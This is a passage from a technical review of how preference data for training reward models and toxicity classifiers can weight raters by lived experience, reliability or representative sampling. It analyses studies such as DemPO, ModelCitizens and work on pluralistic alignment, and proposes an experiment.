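Another option is to train one reward model on the experienced raters and another on everyone else, then combine their scores. In the worked example, the experienced raters' model would score B higher than A by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the other model would score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With equal weights, the average score is 0.49 higher for B. With weights based on the number of raters in each group, it is 0.23 higher for A.

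Averaging rewards gives a nearly unanimous group more influence than averaging votes would, because the group's reward gap is very large. If all ten experienced raters had preferred B, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and B would win the average however little weight the group had. Ten people can easily agree by chance, so the developer needs to penalise extreme rewards in small groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose training the language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest, minus the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. Group size doesn't enter the calculation, so larger groups can't outvote a small one.

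The rule requires the developer to compare one group's rewards with another's, but Bradley-Terry training determines only the gap between two answers' rewards, not the level of either. Suppose the developer sets the reward of A to zero for both groups in the worked example. Choosing A leaves both groups at 0, while choosing B leaves the other raters at −0.41, so the rule picks A. If the developer sets the reward of B to zero instead, choosing A leaves the experienced raters at −1.39, so the rule picks B. The same rater choices can therefore produce either answer, unless the developer has a good reason for a particular zero point.

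The rewards of small groups are also harder to learn. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment in which most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The worst-off rule served the minority well only when that group supplied at least about 20% of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so training relied on a poor estimate of what the group wanted.

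Their remedy is to learn a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons and estimate only how much each group cares about each feature. This works if the groups differ mainly in how they weigh those features. As with Freedman's shared functions, it could fail if the minority notices something that hardly affects anyone else's choices.

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows each rater's group. Chakraborty and colleagues can instead group raters who make similar choices, but those raters might share a taste for short answers rather than a history of abuse. Training with several reward models is also expensive and unstable, according to *MPO* (2025).

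Developers can preserve disagreement among raters without knowing anything about them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of reward models so that the share preferring each answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the worked example, models with 44% of the total weight would prefer B. But different mixtures of opinion can produce the same vote shares, so nobody can recover the original groups from them. A developer who discards raters' identities can keep the 44% but can't later give the ten experienced raters more weight.

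### Weights learned from reliability

A developer who doesn't want to ask about anyone's background can try to learn which raters are reliable from the labels alone. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this for simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. Each rater has a trust value, α, which multiplies the reward gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

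Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together. A rater's trust value rises when their choices agree with the current rewards and drifts toward zero when they choose at random. If a rater consistently disagrees, the value becomes negative and the system reverses their labels, which is useful against saboteurs. In synthetic tests with a majority of reliable raters, the method got the direction right about 99% of the time.

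But like the Community Notes weights, these trust values depend on the pool's own judgments. All raters count equally at the start, so the larger side sets the direction of the rewards, and those rewards then determine how much the system trusts each rater. Hosseini and colleagues say that the method needs a reliable majority. If a dataset is full of coded hatred and most raters have never heard a particular slur, the few who have will look like they are mislabeling on purpose. The system could then count their objections as endorsements.

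Milder methods, which don't reverse anyone's labels, can still take away most of informed raters' influence. Suppose 30% of items contain a coded slur that most raters don't recognise, and everyone makes careless mistakes on 5% of items. Uninformed raters will agree with the majority label about 95% of the time. Informed raters will agree just as often on the ordinary items but only 5% of the time on the coded ones, or 68% overall. If the developer treats these agreement rates as each rater's accuracy, p, and weights raters by the formula for pooling information, ln(p/(1 − p)), uninformed raters get a weight of 2.94 and informed raters get 0.75. Each informed rater would then have about a quarter of the influence of an uninformed one, even on items that don't contain the slur.

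### Asking raters about their experience

Most of these designs depend on knowing what each rater has experienced. A good question describes an event instead of asking about "abuse" or "toxicity", since people may disagree about whether the same messages are abusive even when they have all received them. For example, a developer could ask whether anyone has called the rater an anti-Roma slur to their face or in a message, how often, how recently, and whether threats or violence followed. Separate questions should cover group membership, attitudes, seeing this happen to others, and learning about it through work.

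Munir and colleagues tested a simpler question, which asked raters whether their connection to a topic came from direct personal experience, a close community, professional or academic work, or general interest. Seven raters reported direct experience even though the recruitment filters had classed them as lacking it. Five of the seven were among the 12 raters recruited as outsiders to the posts about religion. The filters were designed to find members of minority religions, but Christians and non-religious people may also have direct experience of religious conflict.

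The timing of the questions also matters. Asking them just before the rating task may change how people rate, so Munir and colleagues asked their control group afterward. But the texts may then influence the answers, as in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Asking in a separate session, days or weeks earlier, reduces both problems. The developer should also repeat the questions from time to time, because people have new experiences and, as Zhang and colleagues note, their beliefs change.

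Crowdsourcing platforms can't stop raters from misstating their background to get more work, according to Zhang and colleagues. Amazon's platform looks for suspicious browser data, for instance, but workers can disguise their location.

When a group is rare, even a low rate of lying can produce more false members than real ones. Suppose 2% of a pool has lived through a harm and 5% of the rest falsely say they have. Only 29% of those who claim the experience will have it. If 80% of the genuine group and 40% of the others prefer answer B, the combined group's support for B will be just 52%. The developer would be giving extra weight mainly to people without the experience. Developers can help prevent this by putting the key questions in a long general survey that doesn't reveal which answers matter, and by checking whether people give the same answers a month later.

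Raters who answer questions about their identity honestly can be exposed. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could link raters' records to other data and reveal, for example, a rater's sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts (a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem) predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographics. Asking for only these facts may be enough to predict ratings, but not to identify who has lived through a particular harm.

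A developer who needs information about raters' experiences to set weights can store each rater's weight and delete the answers behind it. The weights still need protection, because if a published dataset gives ten raters a weight of 9 on comparisons about sexual assault, readers can guess that those raters have experienced it.

### Testing how much the weights matter

No formula gives the right weight, so the developer should check how far the results depend on it. For a single pair, it is easy to calculate the weight at which the two answers tie:

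break-even weight = (other raters' majority for A) / (experienced raters' majority for B)

In the worked example, the other raters prefer A by 54 to 36, a margin of 18, and the experienced raters prefer B by 8 to 2, a margin of 6. The break-even weight for the experienced raters is therefore 18 ÷ 6 = 3. If only 20% of the other raters had preferred B, instead of 40%, it would have been 9. If the experienced raters had split evenly, no weight would have changed the winner.

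The developer can calculate the break-even weight for every pair before training. If few pairs have one between 1 and 9, the choice of weight within that range hardly affects which answers win, though it still affects the reward gaps. If many do, the developer should train reward models at several weights and compare the answers they score highest.

The test should also allow for the small number of experienced raters. When 8 out of 10 prefer B, a 95% interval for the share in the wider group runs from about 49% to 94%. With a weight of 9, B's share of the vote could be from 45% to 67%, even if the other raters' preferences were known exactly, so the data don't establish that B would win with a larger sample of experienced raters.

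As a control, the developer can give the extra weight to ten randomly chosen raters instead and repeat this many times. B's share will average 44% but vary between draws. If the real weights change the results no more than the random ones do, the developer has no evidence that the raters' experience caused the change.

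## What happened when models were trained on selected or reweighted raters

Several research teams have trained models on labels from particular groups of raters, or given some raters more weight than others. They chose or weighted raters by group membership, not by experience of a harm. Their results also depend on which labels or judge they used to decide which model did best.

### Classifiers trained on separate pools of raters

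Goyal and colleagues compared ratings from their African American, LGBTQ and control pools, then trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's labels. Each classifier learned to predict the share of that pool's raters who would call a comment toxic. The table gives each classifier's AUC, which measures how well it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. The bottom row gives the AUC of the Perspective filter, which was trained on far more data.

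| Classifier | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

Of the three new classifiers, the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best on HateCheck, a set of sentences designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech filters. It did worst of the three on Civil Comments, which comes from the same news-commenting platform as the training comments. The African American pool's classifier did worst on HateCheck and best on Civil Comments. Differences in how severe the pools were overall can't explain these rankings, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged. However, only one classifier was trained per pool, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if the training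 were repeated.

Goyal and colleagues point out that no specialised pool labelled HateCheck or Civil Comments. The LGBTQ pool's classifier may have scored badly on Civil Comments because it made mistakes, or because it disagreed with ordinary raters on comments where LGBTQ people do too. They would like developers to report which model is best *according to whom*.

They also conclude that a small dataset from a specialised pool can train a better classifier than a larger dataset from ordinary raters. They cite the classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels, which beat Perspective on HateCheck. But the classifier trained on the control pool's labels also beat Perspective, so specialised raters can't be the whole explanation.

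Training a classifier on one minority group's labels didn't always improve how it handled terms for another. Goyal and colleagues tested how well each classifier separated harmless sentences containing an identity term from toxic sentences without it. The classifier trained on the African American pool's labels did better than the control pool's classifier for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". The one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did better than the control pool's for all three, though only slightly for "gay".

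### Using in-group labels as the answer key

Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the labels that members of the targeted group gave to 6,153 ModelCitizens posts. On the other 669 posts, the model matched the in-group labels 75.2% of the time, 5.5 percentage points more than OpenAI's GPT-o4-mini, the best of the ten existing systems they tested. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on other labels.

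| Training labels | Accuracy | Correct posts out of 669 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 430 |
| Out-group | 72.3% | 484 |
| Majority of in-group and out-group raters | 74.9% | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2% | 503 |

Most of the improvement came from training on these posts, regardless of who labelled them. Even the classifier trained on out-group labels beat GPT-o4-mini, which scored 69.7%. The classifier trained on in-group labels got only two more posts right than the one trained on pooled labels, and 19 more than the one trained on out-group labels. Even the 19-post difference wouldn't be statistically significant if the in-group and out-group classifiers gave different answers on more than about 90 posts.

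The test's design also favours in-group training. A classifier learns to reproduce the labels it was given, so the out-group's classifier might well have scored higher if the test had used out-group labels. Scoring against in-group labels assumes that the in-group is right, which is reasonable for measuring what members of a group find insulting but less reasonable for deciding what a platform should delete.

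The in-group labels are also a noisy standard, because each came from three raters who often disagreed. Out-group panels of three matched those labels on 72.5% of posts in the full dataset, so a classifier with 75.2% accuracy agreed with the in-group labels slightly more often than the out-group panels did.

The classifier trained on in-group labels also scored about 2 to 4 F1 points higher than the untuned model on three other datasets. But that comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on out-group labels, so it can't show that the in-group's judgment caused the improvement.

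### Language models tuned on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models that write replies. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies on five qualities, for 27,375 ratings in total. The qualities included toxicity and emotional awareness, meaning how well a reply recognises and considers the user's feelings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from an open model without safety filters. To vary the replies, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

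Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% refers to a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), so if women rated 20% of replies as toxic, men would rate about 17% as toxic. Race and politics had no significant effect on toxicity ratings but affected ratings of emotional awareness.

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters separately on each group's feedback. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' replies.

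| Comparison | Quality | Difference in ratings | Difference between tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 0.82 times women's | Women's model was 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 1.27 times liberals' | Liberals' model was 4.9 points more aware |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters' odds were 1.44 times White raters' | White raters' model was 4.6 points more aware |

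In every row, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. General strictness isn't an obvious explanation, because it cancels out when the same group rates both replies in a training pair. The groups may have disagreed about particular replies, or one group's labels may have been less noisy. It is also possible that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like White and liberal raters do.

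These results concern the raters' identity rather than their experience, since nobody asked them whether they had been abused. Women rated many replies about women, but the replies Black raters judged were not chosen for their relevance to Black people.

### Why keeping every rating helped

Ali and colleagues also tried five ways of handling disagreement. An average of 3.1 people rated each reply, and about 85% of the time they disagreed at least slightly. The table shows how much each method lowered toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the untuned models.

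| Labels used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's label | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous labels | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The 0.084 gap between the two methods is more than twice the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's feedback. Ali and colleagues see this as evidence that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement is a useful signal.

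The main benefit may have come from reducing noise rather than from preserving minority views, and the table supports this explanation at least as well as the other. With five possible answers and about three raters per reply, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. The majority label was therefore often just one rater's label, which would explain why majority voting and using a single rater's label gave similar results. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every label, even though it also hides who disagreed. The unanimous labels did worst, but they covered only about 260 of the 1,761 replies.

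Finer rating scales also helped. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers dropped the neutral ratings and collapsed the rest into two categories.

### Whether lower toxicity means better service

A model that refused every request would produce almost no toxicity, but it would be useless to the people it was meant to protect. Ali and colleagues had raters score the original replies for helpfulness, but they tested the tuned models only on toxicity, emotional awareness and general knowledge. The general-knowledge test can't show whether a woman asking about harassment would get a useful answer.

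Some groups may want fewer restrictions than outsiders would impose. In ModelCitizens, outsiders often rated posts about women and Black people as harmful when in-group raters considered the posts benign. A chatbot trained to satisfy those in-group raters might use language that a general toxicity judge rates as toxic, such as a reclaimed slur, and so appear to serve them worse.

Checking the judge against people solves this problem only if the check covers the relevant groups. Two experts reviewed 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average, which suggests that its scores are broadly sensible. But it could still lean toward one group's standards on the other 15%, and the tuned models differed by only 3 to 5 points.

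*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the findings of Ali and colleagues to argue that a single benchmark label can encode one group's idea of harm. A reward model can have the same bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of demographic groups, and found a poor match for several groups. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's preferences wasn't enough to fix this.

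A more direct test would be to have new members of each group choose between the tuned models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. If men and women both preferred the model tuned on women's feedback, women's labels would have been more useful for training. If each group preferred the model tuned on its own feedback, the developer would face a conflict over what the chatbot should do.

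### Training on a representative panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested actual rater weights. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Their method, DemPO, uses it to make a pool of raters resemble the public:

1. The developer sets quotas for the panel. Sana and colleagues matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within 10% of each target share.
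2. An algorithm constructs a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas. It makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.
3. Each rater's overall chance of selection is their inclusion probability, π.
4. The developer either draws one panel and trains only on its members' choices (the Hard Panel), or trains on everyone's choices and uses π as the rater weight (the Soft Panel).

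Suppose a pool has 20 people over 60 and 80 younger people, and a panel of 10 must include four people over 60. Each older person has a 20% chance of selection (4/20), and each younger person a 7.5% chance (6/80). In the Soft Panel, an older rater therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as a younger one.

The two options have the same training loss on average. If Lᵢ is rater i's average loss and the panel has k members, rater i adds Lᵢ/k to the panel's loss whenever the lottery selects them, which happens with probability πᵢ. The expected loss is therefore:

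(1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

This is the weighted loss from the previous section, with πᵢ as the weight. The Soft Panel should be more precise, since it uses everyone. In the example, its effective sample size is 80, compared with 10 for a single panel.

Sana and colleagues applied both options to PRISM, a dataset in which people from several countries chatted with AI models and scored their replies. They tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then asked them 3,000 questions based on a 75-clause constitution. About 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on the constitution's principles in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times. In the table, a model gets 4 points for each first place and 0 for each last place, and the passes are roughly how many times training went through the data.

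| Training data | Raters | Passes | 1B score | 3B score | 8B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No tuning | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel's model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, while the Soft Panel's model beat it in only 52.0%. Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of panels grows with model size, but this holds only for the Soft Panel, whose lead over the unweighted pool rose from 0.04 to 0.08 points. The Hard Panel's lead shows no clear trend, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53.

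The Hard Panel's large win is puzzling if representativeness was the cause, because the Soft Panel has the same target and ten times as many raters. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to choose training data, says that reweighting offers finer control than selection but that badly set weights can destabilise training. Such instability seems unlikely to explain the result here, since the weighted and unweighted runs changed the model by almost the same amount.

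Repeated training on the same data is a likelier explanation. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so models trained on smaller datasets made more passes through them, and the scores closely follow the number of passes. The starting models had no chat training, so extra passes may have made them better at answering questions in general. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel's model with fewer steps, and it still ranked first, but even that run made about 12 passes. Chance may also have contributed, because they drew only one panel. Training on several panels of 145 randomly chosen raters would test both explanations.

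The Soft Panel's small advantage isn't clearly due to demographics either. The Soft Panel gave each rater's choices a fixed total weight, whereas the unweighted run gave more influence to people who supplied more comparisons. Although the Hard Panel roughly matched American demographics, only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

### Representativeness against experience

Making a rater pool representative of the public can reduce the influence of people who have lived through a harm. In the earlier worked example, 10 of 100 raters had lived through the harm. Answer B won 44% of the vote when all raters were weighted equally, and 60% when those ten each had a weight of 9. If only 2% of the public has had that experience, matching the public would cut the ten raters' share of the total weight from 10% to 2%, and B's share of the vote would fall to about 41%.

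DemPO's quotas didn't include experience, so they affected experienced raters only through their demographics. But a developer could use the same lottery to favour experience by reserving half the seats for experienced raters. In the example, each of them would then be nine times as likely to be selected as each of the other raters, which gives the same weight of 9 in the Soft Panel. A Hard Panel could have at most 20 members, because there are only ten experienced raters.

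The constitution would be a poor test of that panel because it reflects principles that a broad sample of Americans supported, while the extra weight is meant to give people who have suffered a harm more influence than their numbers alone would.

### Weights that favour the worst-served group

A developer can also adjust each group's weight during training, according to how well the model is serving that group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, tried this with federated training, in which each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. Federated training could suit people who don't want to give a developer their history of abuse.

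The experiment treated each country in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, as a group. Google's small Gemma 2 2B model predicted how people would answer each question, either as the share choosing each option or as a ranking of the options. A separate model for each country scored the predictions, and the server combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using adaptive weights.

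The adaptive weights are proportional to e^((1 − past score)/0.1). If the model's past scores are 0.9 for one country and 0.8 for another, the weights are 27% and 73%. The server uses these weights only when the standard deviation of the countries' scores is more than about a third of their mean. Otherwise it takes a plain average.

The choice of rule often made little difference. In one version of the first task, the countries' scores were so close that the adaptive rule would normally have been the same as a plain average, and the two gave the same results on most measures. Srewa and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights best protect the worst-served group. But in one ranking experiment where they claim this, the worst-served country scored 0.45 with adaptive weights and 0.47 with a plain average. The average score across countries was higher with adaptive weights, at 0.61 compared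 with 0.58, and their discussion gives the 0.61 as the worst-served group's score.

Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy every group at once. Harder conflicts, such as whether a chatbot may joke about a minority, would test these rules better.

### The missing experiment

No published reward model seems to give raters extra weight for lived experience. Some proposals weight raters on other grounds. For example, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to people whose answers are inconsistent.

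Researchers could fill the gap by collecting raters' comparisons of chatbot replies about one kind of harm, such as threats against a minority, and recording each rater's identity separately from their experiences. They would then train reward models on the same comparisons, weighting the raters differently for each model.

| Raters with extra weight | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Provides a baseline |
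| Members of the targeted group who have received such threats | Tests lived experience |
| Members who have neither received nor seen such threats | Separates experience from membership |
| Members who have only seen others threatened | Separates being a target from being a witness |
| Randomly chosen raters | Shows the effect of relying on fewer people |

The groups given extra weight should be the same size, and researchers should repeat each run with different raters so that the result doesn't depend on which raters were picked. Each label must stay linked to the rater who gave it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that what reweighting can achieve depends on whether the weights can take individual identities into account.

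Researchers would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot. New people who had received such threats, members of the group who hadn't, and ordinary users would compare the copies' replies without knowing which copy wrote each one. The test should include questions with checkable answers, such as whether a phrase is a known threat. It should also include harmless requests that look risky, such as a user asking what a slur means, to detect a chatbot that is preferred because it refuses too much.

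If giving extra weight to raters with experience improved the checkable answers more than the other weights did, it would have added knowledge. If it only made people who had received threats happier with the replies, the case for it would depend on the argument that they should have more say. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons from each group of judges, but a 52% win rate like the Soft Panel's takes about 4,900.

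Researchers could run a pilot with existing data. The toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues recorded whether raters had been targets of toxic content, so researchers could train one classifier that gives those raters' labels extra weight and compare it with another that gives the same weight to randomly chosen raters. The PluriHarms data from Li and colleagues are closer to chatbot safety, but they come from only 100 raters and don't record attacks on the rater separately.
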